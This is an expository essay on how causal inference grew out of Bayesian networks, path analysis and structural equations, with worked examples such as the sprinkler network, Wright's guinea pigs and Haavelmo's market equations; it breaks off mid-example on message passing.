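# Directed graphs, Bayesian networks and the do-calculus: how causal inference grew out of probabilistic graphical models

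## Joint distributions, directed graphs, and the difference between seeing and doing

Causal inference is the study of what happens when someone intervenes, such as what a drug does to the patients who take it or what a price cap does to demand. It needs more than a record of how things vary together. Hospital files on who took a drug and how they fared are not enough by themselves to predict what prescribing it would do, because the patients who took it may already have differed from the others. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe three main frameworks for predicting the effects of actions from such records: potential outcomes, structural equation models and directed acyclic graphs.

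During the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers used directed graphs to store probabilities and calculate with them, in a structure known as a Bayesian network. By the mid-1990s some of the same researchers, the best known being Judea Pearl of UCLA, were using these graphs to calculate the effects of actions. Pearl had also worked out three rules, the do-calculus, for calculating such effects when some of the variables are hidden. The graphs looked the same, but an arrow now stood for a cause. A little probability theory and an example small enough to work by hand will show how much this adds.

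### Probabilities over several variables

A random variable is a quantity or question with several possible values and a probability for each, such as whether it rained today. By convention, a capital X stands for the variable and a lowercase x for one of its values. The joint distribution of X1, ..., Xn assigns a probability, P(x1, ..., xn), to every combination of their values, and these probabilities sum to 1.

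All other probabilities concerning the same variables follow from the joint distribution by addition and division. Adding up the combinations in which X has the value x gives P(x). The conditional probability of y given x is

P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x),

which is the share of the x cases in which y also holds. Multiplying out gives P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x). The same joint probability also equals P(y) P(x | y), so anyone who has the probabilities in one direction can work out those in the other:

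P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y).

This is Bayes's rule. It holds regardless of which variable came first in time or which, if either, caused the other.

Two variables X and Y are independent if P(x | y) = P(x) for all their values, so learning Y does not change the probability of X. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) whenever y and z can occur together. In that case, once Z is known, learning Y gives no further information about X. Neither property implies the other.

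### A graph and its tables

A directed graph consists of variables with arrows between some of them. If no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables reachable from it along the arrows. Wang and colleagues introduce DAGs first as bare graphs, in which the arrows have no meaning, then as probabilistic models, and finally as causal models.

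A Bayesian network gives them a probabilistic meaning. It is a DAG together with a probability table for each variable given its parents, and the product of the tables is the joint distribution:

P(x1, ..., xn) = product over all i of P(xi | parents of xi).

The stock example concerns a garden sprinkler. In Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009), the opening chapter of the textbook *Causality*, it has five variables, one of them for whether the pavement is slippery. Four are enough, each with two values. The season is dry or rainy, the sprinkler is on or off, it rains or it does not, and the pavement is wet or not. The arrows are Season → Sprinkler, Season → Rain, Sprinkler → Wet and Rain → Wet, and the tables are these:

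- Season: P(dry) = 0.5
- Sprinkler: P(on | dry) = 0.8, P(on | rainy) = 0.2
- Rain: P(rain | dry) = 0.1, P(rain | rainy) = 0.6
- Wet: P(wet | on, rain) = 0.99, P(wet | on, no rain) = 0.9, P(wet | off, rain) = 0.8, P(wet | off, no rain) = 0.1

That makes nine numbers. The remaining probabilities, such as P(off | dry) = 0.2, are whatever is left over from 1. Multiplying the tables together yields the joint distribution, with its sixteen entries:

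| Season | Sprinkler | Rain | Pavement wet | Pavement not wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | on | yes | 0.0396 | 0.0004 |
| dry | on | no | 0.3240 | 0.0360 |
| dry | off | yes | 0.0080 | 0.0020 |
| dry | off | no | 0.0090 | 0.0810 |
| rainy | on | yes | 0.0594 | 0.0006 |
| rainy | on | no | 0.0360 | 0.0040 |
| rainy | off | yes | 0.1920 | 0.0480 |
| rainy | off | no | 0.0160 | 0.1440 |

The largest entry, for instance, is the probability of a dry season with the sprinkler on, no rain and a wet pavement, which is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324.

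Without the graph, someone would have to supply fifteen of these entries, the sixteenth being the remainder. The difference between fifteen and nine comes from a step that is easy to miss. For any four variables whatever, and in any order, repeated use of the definition of conditional probability gives

P(season, sprinkler, rain, wet) = P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season, sprinkler) × P(wet | season, sprinkler, rain).

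With two-valued variables, these factors need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, as many as the full joint distribution. The graph reduces this number because it lacks two arrows. There is no arrow between Sprinkler and Rain, so the two are assumed to be conditionally independent given the season. P(rain | season, sprinkler) therefore simplifies to P(rain | season), which saves two numbers. There is also no arrow from Season to Wet, so the season is irrelevant to whether the pavement is wet once we know about the sprinkler and the rain, which saves four more. As a probabilistic model, the assumptions of a Bayesian network lie in its missing arrows, since a DAG with an arrow between every pair of variables could fit any distribution.

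The table satisfies the first assumption. Rain has a probability of 0.35 overall but only 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20 when the sprinkler is on, so the two variables are not independent. Within the dry season, however, the probability of rain is 0.1 whether the sprinkler is on (0.04 / 0.40) or off (0.01 / 0.10). The sprinkler gives information about rain only because it gives information about the season. In larger graphs, finding all the independences that follow from the missing arrows requires a systematic test called d-separation.

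The saving hardly matters for four variables, but it is large for thirty. A joint distribution over n two-valued variables needs 2^n − 1 numbers, which is more than a billion when n is 30, whereas a network in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 240. *The Bayesian Network Representation*, a chapter of Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's textbook on graphical models, adds that no human expert could supply so many probabilities, most of them tiny and attached to events nobody has ever thought about, and that estimating them from data would take impractically large samples. A network is also easier to extend. Putting slipperiness back into the sprinkler example, with Wet as its only parent, means adding one table with two numbers and leaving the other tables alone, while the whole explicit joint distribution would have to be rewritten.

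So far, the arrows represent only conditional probabilities. The assumptions behind them are about which variables give information about which others, and they don't require the season to cause anything.

### Seeing the sprinkler on, and turning it on

Suppose a passer-by notices that the sprinkler is running. Sprinklers run mostly in the dry season, so the season is probably dry, and rain is less likely than the passer-by would otherwise have thought. Now suppose instead that the passer-by, knowing nothing about the sprinkler, turns it on. It is then running because of the passer-by, whatever the season, so it is not evidence about the season or about rain. The pavement will very likely be wet in both cases, but the probabilities differ, because the passer-by has a reason to expect less rain only after finding the sprinkler already running.

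An ordinary conditional probability answers the question about noticing. It covers only the days when the sprinkler happened to be on in the usual course of things. Turning the sprinkler on interferes with that course, and the sixteen entries describe only how often each combination occurs when nobody interferes. Pearl uses a separate symbol, do(on), for setting a variable from outside. According to *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, even a completely specified joint distribution is not enough to work out what such an action would do.

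The difference between seeing and doing is harmless in the sprinkler example, but it can be large enough to reverse the advice. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example. People who take marijuana are more likely than others to take hard drugs. Suppose that some people are prone to drugs in general, which leads them to take both, and that the side effects of marijuana reduce the appetite for harder drugs. Learning that a person takes marijuana then raises the probability that they take hard drugs, because it is a sign of proneness. Giving a person marijuana may lower that probability, because being given the drug is not a sign of proneness and only the side effects matter. Poole and Mackworth do not insist that drug use works this way, and a reader may doubt it, but the correlation alone cannot rule it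 out.

### Fire, smoke and the direction of an arrow

The graph does not by itself contain what the joint distribution lacks, even though the sprinkler network has an arrow from Season to Sprinkler and none back. The problem already appears in the smallest network with an arrow, Fire → Smoke, which Pearl (2019) uses to introduce the subject in *Causality*, a section for Stuart Russell's textbook on artificial intelligence.

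The networks Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire can represent the same joint distribution, whatever the probabilities. For example, let P(fire) = 0.1, P(smoke | fire) = 0.9 and P(smoke | no fire) = 0.1. The joint distribution is then 0.09 for fire with smoke, 0.01 for fire without smoke, 0.09 for smoke without fire, and 0.81 for neither. The network Smoke → Fire needs a table for smoke alone and a table for fire given smoke. Adding the two entries with smoke gives P(smoke) = 0.18. Bayes's rule gives P(fire | smoke) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5 and P(fire | no smoke) = 0.01 / 0.82, or about 0.012. Multiplying the new tables gives 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 for fire with smoke, as before, and the other three entries also match.

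So the two networks represent the same joint distribution, and no number of observations of fire and smoke could favour one over the other. Pearl remarks that most people find this hard to accept because they know that putting out the fire stops the smoke and that clearing the smoke does nothing to the fire. They are right about that, but they did not learn it from the four numbers.

Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, give an example in which the causal structure isn't known in advance. Patients on a certain drug have high blood pressure more often than other patients. The drug may raise blood pressure, high blood pressure may lead people to take the drug, or an illness may be responsible for both. In the last case, the association is due to a common cause, which is called confounding. The same joint distribution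 over drug and blood pressure is compatible with all three explanations, but they lead to different predictions about the next patient who is prescribed the drug.

Adding variables does not remove the problem. In the sprinkler network, one can reverse Season → Sprinkler and leave the other arrows as they are. The new tables have P(on) = 0.5, P(dry | on) = 0.8 and P(dry | off) = 0.2, which happen to be the same numbers as before, and the sixteen entries of the joint distribution do not change. Read causally, however, the new graph would imply that switching on a sprinkler brings on the dry season.

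*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* gives a recipe for building a network from the variables in any order. For each variable in turn, we find a smallest set of earlier variables that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant, and draw arrows from that set to the variable. If we start with the pavement and end with the season, the arrows run from Wet to Sprinkler and Rain, from Sprinkler to Rain, and from both Sprinkler and Rain to Season. This graph is also a correct Bayesian network for the same distribution, but it needs eleven numbers where the original needed nine, and its tables would be hard to estimate by intuition (how likely is rain, given a wet pavement and a sprinkler that is off?).

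The directions of the arrows are not wholly arbitrary. If we reverse only Sprinkler → Wet, no choice of tables will reproduce the sixteen entries, and around 1990 several researchers began to use facts of this kind to recover some arrows from data. But these are still facts about probabilities, and predicting what happens when somebody turns the tap requires a further assumption. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), a thesis on learning graphs from data, accordingly treats the directions in an ordinary Bayesian network as having no causal interpretation. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, likewise allows that a DAG can be a valid record of independences along an order that is neither causal nor chronological.

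In practice, hardly anyone builds networks in perverse orders. Pearl's explanation is that people who draw these graphs rely mostly on what they know about causes, often without noticing, and that they find a judgement such as "the season affects the pavement only through the water" far easier to make than a bare judgement of conditional independence. That seems right as a description of modellers. It also means that they use causal knowledge to build the network before they calculate any probabilities from it. For causal networks, Pearl would instead have the modeller start by asking the expert which variable responds to which, such as whether smoke responds to fire or fire to smoke. Poole and Mackworth offer a test that is closer to experiment. A table for a light given its switch describes a causal mechanism if the light has the same chance of being on whether someone puts the switch up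 or merely finds it up. The table for the switch given the light would fail this test, since unscrewing the bulb turns off the light without moving the switch.

Both proposals use something other than the joint distribution to decide which way an arrow points. The network itself doesn't show whether its arrows are causal. As Wurm and colleagues observe, a causal Bayesian network is formally just a Bayesian network, with the same kind of graph and tables, whose arrows happen to follow the true causal order. Beginning with a geneticist, people had drawn causal arrows and argued about what justified them for decades before anyone called a graph a Bayesian network.

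## Path diagrams and systems of equations, 1918–1960

The geneticist Sewall Wright went to work on animal breeding at the US Department of Agriculture in 1915. Biologists already used the correlation, a number between −1 and 1, to measure how closely two traits vary together. But a correlation lumps together all the reasons for an association, and Wright wanted to separate their contributions. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) traces the first attempt to a 1918 paper on rabbit bones. That paper had no diagrams, and the first one probably appeared in a 1920 study of guinea pig coats.

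### Tracing paths

A path diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A two-headed arrow joins variables that are correlated for reasons the investigator leaves open. Wright measured every variable in standard deviations from its average (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely the values spread) and took each effect to be a weighted sum of its causes:

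Y = aX + bZ + U.

The weights a and b are the path coefficients, and the disturbance U stands for everything else that affects Y. If b is 0.5, raising Z by one standard deviation while X stays the same raises Y by half a standard deviation. A structural equation like this one describes how a variable gets its value from its parents and a disturbance, and it is supposed to still hold when somebody changes the other equations in the system.

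An equation alone does not show which variable is the cause. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the example of a disease X and a symptom Y, for which Wright would have written y = βx + u. The equation can be rearranged to give the disease in terms of the symptom, so only the arrow in the diagram shows that the disease is the cause. Pearl considers Wright's combination of equation and diagram the earliest attempt to express mathematically that symptoms do not cause diseases.

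Wright also used the diagram to calculate the correlation between two variables. He listed the routes connecting them, multiplied the coefficients along each route, and added up the products. A route may go backwards along arrows and then forwards, but never forwards and then backwards, and it may use at most one two-headed arrow. Two variables are therefore correlated through a common cause but not through a common effect. For example, rain and the sprinkler are not correlated merely because both wet the pavement.

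One of Wright's applications concerned the birth weight of guinea pigs. Animals from large litters are lighter, and there are two obvious explanations: large litters arrive sooner, or each animal grows more slowly in the womb. The correlations were −0.66 between weight and litter size, 0.56 between weight and length of gestation, and −0.48 between gestation and litter size. In the diagram, litter size affects weight by one route through gestation and another through the rate of growth, which Wright had not measured. Let b be the coefficient from gestation to weight, and let g be the product of the two coefficients on the route through growth. Tracing the routes gives

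−0.66 = g − 0.48b (weight and litter size),

0.56 = b − 0.48g (weight and gestation).

The solution is b = 0.32 and g = −0.51. The correlation of −0.66 is the sum of −0.51 through growth and −0.48 × 0.32 = −0.15 through gestation. Wright concluded that litter size affected weight more than three times as much through growth as through gestation.

Geary (1975), in *The Method of Path Coefficients and OLS Regression*, reexamined this calculation and was struck by how little the unmeasured variable had to do with growth. In the algebra, that variable is whatever else determines weight, and "growth" is just a name for it. An ordinary regression, which finds the weighted sum of gestation and litter size that best predicts weight, gives the same 0.32 and −0.51. Wright called the two analyses mathematically identical. Here the diagram added only a reason to read −0.51 as the part of the effect of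 litter size that does not pass through gestation, and that reading depends on the arrows being correct.

### Where the arrows come from

In 1922, Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University argued in the journal *Genetics* that the arrows had no legitimate source. He took his philosophy from Karl Pearson, the dominant statistician of the period, who held that causation is just perfect correlation, a limit that no real pair of quantities reaches. On that view, it made no sense to contrast correlation with causation, as Wright had done the year before in "Correlation and Causation".

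Niles also objected, on more practical grounds, that every cause in a diagram has causes of its own, which have further causes, so a true diagram would have to "cover the whole universe". Niles thought a simple sketch drawn in advance could not represent how the variables really act on one another. Niles added some examples in which the method appeared to give impossible coefficients, but Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, points out that their diagrams had no arrowheads. Without arrowheads, nobody can tell which routes the tracing rule allows. Niles later blamed the draughtsman for leaving them out, which is hard to believe because the calculations ignored the directions too.

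In a 1923 reply, Wright rejected the "preposterous claim" that path coefficients provide a general way of deducing causal relations. The method combined correlations with whatever the investigator already knew about causes. Wright had written in 1921 that where this knowledge was uncertain, the investigator could still use the method to work out the consequences of a particular hypothesis. Niles answered that the mathematics seemed sound enough if one granted the assumptions, but would not grant them.

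The disagreement was therefore narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. In genetics, Wright often had causal knowledge from other sources. The 1920 coat study divided the influences on an animal's pattern into heredity, the environment that littermates share before birth, and irregularities of development. Mendel's laws supplied the coefficients linking the genes of parents and offspring, and the correlations between relatives supplied most of the rest. In a randomly mating group, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and irregular development for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the shared environment. Nobody could have derived these percentages from the correlations alone, but it was reasonable to assume that genes pass from parent to offspring and not the other way.

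Wright's answer to the point about the whole universe was weaker. He said that in practice one can isolate a part of it satisfactorily. Dong regards Niles's objection as a real challenge that nobody could meet properly until much later. The later answer is that a diagram can leave out more remote causes as long as the outside influences on its variables are independent of one another. Their independence is a further causal assumption. In the birth-weight example, a mother's poor health might both shorten gestation and slow growth, and then 0.32 would no longer be the effect of gestation.

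### Reversing one arrow

Three variables are enough to show how much depends on the directions. Let X be how much people exercise, Z how well they sleep and Y how good their mood is, all in standard deviations. Suppose first that exercise improves sleep, with a coefficient of 0.6 for X → Z, and that both improve mood, with 0.5 for Z → Y and 0.3 for X → Y. The tracing rule gives these correlations:

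- X and Z: 0.6
- X and Y: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6
- Z and Y: 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.68

The total effect of X on Y comes only from paths that follow the arrows forwards all the way. The two here are the direct path (0.3) and the path through sleep (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so getting people to exercise one standard deviation more improves their mood by 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 standard deviations.

Now suppose that exercise has no effect on sleep, but that people who sleep well have more energy to exercise. The arrow becomes Z → X, again with a coefficient of 0.6, and nothing else changes. The correlation between exercise and mood is still 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5, but the second term is now confounding, because it comes from a path that goes back from exercise to sleep and then forward to mood. Making people exercise does not improve their sleep, so the effect on their mood is only 0.3.

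| | X → Z | Z → X |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of X and Z | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of X and Y | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correlation of Z and Y | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Total effect of X on Y | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total effect of Z on Y | 0.5 | 0.68 |

If the disturbances are normally distributed, the two diagrams imply the same joint distribution, not just the same correlations. The fire and smoke example presented the same difficulty, but here the size of the error is known. Someone who picks the wrong arrow will estimate the benefit of exercise at either twice or half its true value.

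### Equations as experiments

Economists faced a harder version of the problem because prices and quantities affect each other. Sewall Wright had applied path coefficients to the hog market with help from his father, the economist Philip Wright. This required a variable that affected supply but not demand. The previous year's corn crop affected how many hogs farmers could fatten but presumably not how much people liked pork, so Sewall Wright could estimate how buyers responded to price from the price changes that followed a good or bad crop. He estimated that a 1% rise in price reduced the quantity demanded by about 0.94%.

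In 1943 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo examined what equations in such a system mean, in an article called "The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations". A small system with made-up numbers shows the difficulty. Let q be the quantity that buyers order and p the price that sellers charge, both as deviations from their averages:

q = −p + u,

p = 0.5q + v.

The disturbance u represents shifts in buyers' tastes and v represents shifts in sellers' costs. They are independent, each with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. Solving the two equations gives q = (2u − 2v)/3 and p = (u + 2v)/3. The slope from a regression of quantity on price is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of price. The covariance is −2/9 and the variance is 5/9, so the slope is −0.4.

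But the coefficient in the buyers' equation is −1. The regression gives a different slope because a surge in demand raises price and quantity together, which hides part of the buyers' reaction to price. No amount of extra data would bring the slope closer to −1. The −1 therefore does not summarize how prices and quantities vary together in the records, and Haavelmo had to explain what else it could be.

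Haavelmo explained that the equation describes a hypothetical experiment. If someone set the price and left the buyers' behaviour alone, the quantity would fall by one unit for each unit increase in price. The 1943 article used consumption and income, and considered a government that adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level while consumers behave as before. In a monograph the following year, Haavelmo distinguished the experiments that economists would like to run from those that occur naturally, which they only observe. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, credits Haavelmo as the first to recognise that economic models could guide policy in this way.

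Herbert Simon, who soon afterwards helped to found artificial intelligence research, approached the subject from the structure of the equations. In "Causal Ordering and Identifiability" (1953), Simon defined one variable as causally prior to another if the system has to be solved for it first. Simon's illustration was that bad weather leads to a small wheat crop, which leads to a high price. With invented numbers, the system might be

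w = 5, c = 2w, p = 20 − c.

The first equation alone gives the weather, the second then gives a crop of 10, and the third gives a price of 10. The causal order is therefore weather, crop, price.

Other equations can have the same solution. For example, p = 10, c = 20 − p and w = c/2 also give a price of 10, a crop of 10 and weather of 5, but now the price comes first and the weather last. To exclude such systems, Simon required the equations to correspond to mechanisms that an experimenter, or nature, could alter separately. If farmers adopt a better variety of wheat that yields 3w instead of 2w, only the crop equation changes in the first system. In the second, both p = 10 and w = c/2 stop being true, which suggests that they do not describe separate mechanisms. Knowledge of which mechanisms are separate has to come from outside the solution, like the arrows in Wright's diagrams.

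If mechanisms are separate, it should be possible to replace one and keep the others. Robert Strotz and Herman Wold made this into a procedure in 1960, in "Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems". To represent an outside agency taking control of a variable, they wiped out the equation that normally determines it and put the chosen value in its place. If a regulator fixes the price at one unit above its average, the system of buyers and sellers becomes

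q = −p + u,

p = 1.

The average quantity is now −1. In the unregulated market, when the price happens to be one unit above its average, the expected quantity is only 0.4 below its own average. The two results differ only because setting the price, unlike observing it, deletes the equation p = 0.5q + v. If the regulator instead fixes the quantity at one unit above its average, we delete the buyers' equation, and the sellers' equation gives an average price of 0.5.

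Haavelmo's government reached the same result less directly. In the market example, it would add a subsidy or tax g to the sellers' equation, p = 0.5q + v + g, and adjust it continually to keep the price at 1. The equation then determines only the size of g. It no longer restricts p or q, so it can be dropped.

Before the intervention, the diagram has an arrow from price to quantity and another from quantity to price, so it is not a DAG. Deleting the sellers' equation removes the loop. Wold generally preferred systems without loops, which economists call recursive.

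### Structural equations and regressions

By 1960, the literature contained causal diagrams, an interpretation of equations as experiments and a way of representing an intervention. But the models were almost always linear, and structural equations without a fixed mathematical form came later. A path coefficient gives the effect of one variable on another as a single number, whatever the circumstances. In the previous section's garden example, turning on the sprinkler raises the probability of a wet pavement by 0.8 when it is not raining and by only 0.19 when it is, and no single coefficient can express both. Dong raises the same difficulty about guinea pigs, where a gene may have different effects in different environments.

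There was also no general way to find out which independences a diagram implied, though people could work them out by hand in small cases. Wright's *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931) used intelligence-test data that the psychologist Barbara Burks had collected from families with adopted children and from similar families raising their own. Wright assumed that the adoptive parents' scores were connected with a child's score only through the home environment. If so, the correlation between parents' and child's scores should equal the correlation between parents' scores and home environment (0.86, taken from the families raising their own children) multiplied by the correlation between home environment and child's score (0.29). The product is about 0.25, close to the 0.23 Burks had found. This amounts to testing a missing arrow, but neither Wright nor the sociologists who took up path diagrams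 in the 1960s had a rule for finding all such tests in a diagram of any size. Pearl regards this as their main handicap.

Wright also used these data to warn against confusing a structural equation with a regression. When Wright regressed children's scores on their parents' scores and their home environment, the coefficient for the home was +0.35 among adopted children and −0.13 among children living with their own parents. Read causally, this would mean that a better home helps adopted children and slightly harms the others. Wright said that these were prediction equations and that nobody had any right to interpret them biologically. The regression left out the children's heredity, which is related to the parents' scores only when the parents are the biological ones. A diagram that included heredity removed the contradiction. For the children living with their own parents, however, the diagram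 had five unknown coefficients and only four equations, so Wright had to take information about the home's effect from the adopted group.

Structural equations are easy to confuse with regressions because, in a recursive system with independent disturbances, fitting each equation by ordinary regression gives the right coefficients, and the structural equation and the regression look exactly alike on paper. According to Pearl, many social scientists eventually forgot the difference. In his account, the turning point was LISREL, a 1970s program by the statistician Karl Jöreskog that fitted a whole system of equations to data and reported how good the fit was. Its users came to think they were doing ordinary statistics. By 1987 the methodologist Bengt Muthén was advising them against even thinking in terms of cause and effect.

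Pearl has a stake in this story of decline, which ends with the arrival of Pearl's own graphs, but it has some independent support. Dong reports that Henry Wallace, a friendly correspondent of Wright's and later US Vice President, could not see how the method differed from multiple regression. Geary in 1975 described it as regression without a disturbance term, but also thought that Wright's insistence on a causal order was what could make the separate coefficients meaningful. Denis and Legerski, psychologists whose case does not rely on Pearl's argument, go further and recommend the regression reading. They regard path analysis as a more powerful relative of multiple regression, and say that people should describe its results without causal words unless they have other grounds for causal claims.

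Yet they recommend this because so many textbooks still introduced path analysis with a discussion of causation, which does not suggest that the causal reading had died out. Their history also includes careful users. Burks wrote in 1928 that the method cannot itself uncover what is cause and what is effect. The sociologist Hubert Blalock held in 1964 that causal inferences belong to theory and that data can establish only covariation and sequence in time. These examples don't show how common such views were, but they fit Pearl's claim less well than the weaker claim that the causal reading survived, though its users disagreed about what it meant and had no notation to distinguish it from regression.

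In economics, Haavelmo, who had proposed the experimental interpretation, gave up econometric research after returning to Oslo from the United States in 1947. His later paper on the meaning of structural models, *Structural Models and Econometrics* (2015), was ready for a conference in Uppsala in 1954 but was not published for six decades.

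## How statistics, decision analysis and artificial intelligence arrived at Bayesian networks, 1979–1988

From the 1970s onwards, statisticians, decision analysts and artificial intelligence researchers developed graphs that, unlike most path diagrams, were not restricted to linear equations. The statisticians wanted to simplify tables of counts, the decision analysts wanted to diagram decisions, and the AI researchers wanted to write programs that could reason from uncertain evidence. All three groups arrived at a DAG whose conditional probability tables multiply to give a joint distribution.

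### A calculus of independence

The British statistician Philip Dawid treated conditional independence as a concept with rules of its own, where others had checked for it by calculation in one model after another. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, argued that a few simple properties of it underlie much of the theory of statistical inference. Dawid wrote X ⊥⊥ Y | Z for "X is independent of Y given Z", where each letter can stand for a set of variables. The properties now have these names:

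- Symmetry: if X ⊥⊥ Y | Z, then Y ⊥⊥ X | Z.
- Decomposition: if X ⊥⊥ {Y, W} | Z, then X ⊥⊥ Y | Z.
- Weak union: if X ⊥⊥ {Y, W} | Z, then X ⊥⊥ W | {Z, Y}.
- Contraction: if X ⊥⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥⊥ W | {Z, Y}, then X ⊥⊥ {Y, W} | Z.

Suppose a rumour passes from A to B to C to D, and each person hears it only from the one before. We assume that C ⊥⊥ A | B and that D ⊥⊥ {A, B} | C. It seems obvious that D is also independent of A given B, and we can prove it from the four properties. Weak union turns the second assumption into D ⊥⊥ A | {B, C}. By symmetry, A ⊥⊥ D | {B, C} and A ⊥⊥ C | B. Contraction combines these into A ⊥⊥ {C, D} | B, and decomposition then gives A ⊥⊥ D | B. The proof uses no numerical probabilities, so it holds for any probabilities that satisfy the two assumptions.

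Dawid's topics included causal inference, and at least one philosopher arrived at the same properties of conditional independence while working on causation. In *On the Properties of Conditional Independence*, Spohn recalls submitting a manuscript on stochastic and causal independence to a philosophy journal in 1978.

Other statisticians were using graphs to simplify contingency tables, which count people or things by several variables at once, such as smoking, sex and disease. In 1980, John Darroch, Steffen Lauritzen and Terry Speed drew a node for each variable and joined two nodes with a line, without an arrowhead, unless the variables were independent given all the others. In 1984, in "Recursive Causal Models", Harri Kiiveri, Speed and John Carlin brought back the arrows of path diagrams like Sewall Wright's. They wanted to capture what was essential in these diagrams, and they proved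 a theorem connecting the independences a diagram expresses with a factorisation of the joint distribution. The theorem covered both linear equations and contingency tables. It gave the diagram a precise meaning as a description of a distribution, but it did not cover what happens when someone changes a variable.

### Decisions as nodes

The decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson wanted a notation that a computer could process and that people without technical training could read. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) was a technical report in 1981. Horvitz (2005) writes in *From the Guest Editor* that it had no archival publication until a journal printed it 24 years later, and that interested readers had to track down copies. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and say that they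 replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees.

An influence diagram contains decisions as well as uncertain quantities. An arrow from a variable into an uncertain quantity means that the quantity's probabilities depend on the variable. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the decision-maker will know the variable's value when choosing. For example, a company can test a site before deciding whether to drill for oil. The arrows are Oil → Test, Test → Drill, Oil → Profit and Drill → Profit. The probability of oil is 0.2, and the test is positive with probability 0.9 if there is oil and 0.3 if there is not. Drilling costs $1 million, and oil is worth $3 million.

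Geologists can estimate how often the test detects oil, but the company needs to know how likely oil is after a given result. It therefore uses Bayes's rule to reverse the arrow from Oil to Test. The probability of a positive test is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. The probability of oil is then 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43, after a positive test and 0.02 / 0.58, or about 0.03, after a negative one. On average, drilling gains about $0.29 million after a positive test and loses about $0.90 million after a negative one, so the company should drill only if the test is positive.

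Howard and Matheson used an arrow between two uncertain quantities to mean that knowing one might be relevant to the probability of the other. The reversed diagram therefore does not imply that a test causes oil to be present. Howard later preferred the name "relevance diagram" for diagrams without decisions.

The decision node, Drill, has no probability table because the company chooses its value, and the arrow from Drill to Profit shows that profit depends on that choice. Influence diagrams could therefore represent an action, but only if someone had already drawn it as a node. The sprinkler network has no decision node, so to work out what happens when a passer-by turns on the sprinkler, we would have to add one or find a rule for acting on an ordinary variable. Later decision-theoretic accounts of causation build on the idea of adding a node.

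Researchers disagree about how much influence diagrams affected artificial intelligence. In a 2005 retrospective, also called *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl saw only a "mild influence" on automated reasoning, because the original version lacked formal foundations for encoding independences and computing efficiently. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, saw a substantial impact, both on research into decisions under uncertainty and, less directly, elsewhere. Pearl was comparing influence diagrams with his own networks, which may explain part of the difference. Decision analysis also reached AI researchers in other ways. One of the first papers on belief networks, by Jin Kim and Pearl, presents its method as a generalisation of Bayesian methods for trees, for which it cites a 1973 handbook of decision analysis.

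### Rules and certainty factors

In the 1970s, many AI researchers were building expert systems, programs meant to reproduce the judgement of a specialist. They interviewed the specialist and wrote down the answers as rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing bacterial infections, had several hundred rules that led from evidence to a hypothesis. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 showing how strongly the evidence counted against or for the hypothesis.

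If two rules supported the same hypothesis with certainties x and y, MYCIN combined them into x + y(1 − x). Two rules with certainty 0.6 each gave 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. This is reasonable if the rules use unrelated findings. If both findings depend on one blood sample that a nurse may have mislabelled, the second adds much less evidence, but the formula still gives 0.84.

Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983) illustrates a worse problem with a story. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes at work to say that the burglar alarm at Holmes's house is ringing. On the way home, Holmes hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, and he worries less about burglars. A program might have the rules "if there is an earthquake, the alarm rings" and "if the alarm rings, there is a burglar". The radio report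 would then raise the certainty the program assigns to the alarm and, through the alarm, to the burglar. Each rule is sensible, but the alarm is weaker evidence of a burglar when it has another explanation, and the second rule does not account for this.

Pearl objected that AI researchers had given up on probability too early. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he called it a "myth" that a respectable program for uncertain reasoning had to distort or ignore some principles of probability. This was a little unfair to PROSPECTOR, a mineral exploration program that already used a form of Bayesian updating. Looking back in *Engines of Evidence* (2016), Pearl put the complaint differently, saying that the rule-based systems modelled the expert when they should have modelled the disease. New rules interfered with old ones, and a change in hospital procedure could mean rewriting the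 whole system.

Researchers who avoided probability usually did so because it required too much computation. A network stores the joint distribution compactly, but a program that answers questions by adding up the distribution's entries still has to go through them all. Pearl wanted to calculate with the network directly. The idea came from a psychological model of reading, in which a reader uses expectations about a sentence to recognise the letters on the page, and uses the letters to revise those expectations. In a probabilistic version, each variable would have its own small processor, which would communicate only with its neighbours in the graph.

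### Passing messages along a chain

Suppose a patient may have an infection (A), which often causes a fever (B), which usually produces a high reading on a cheap thermometer (C). The graph is A → B → C, and the tables are these:

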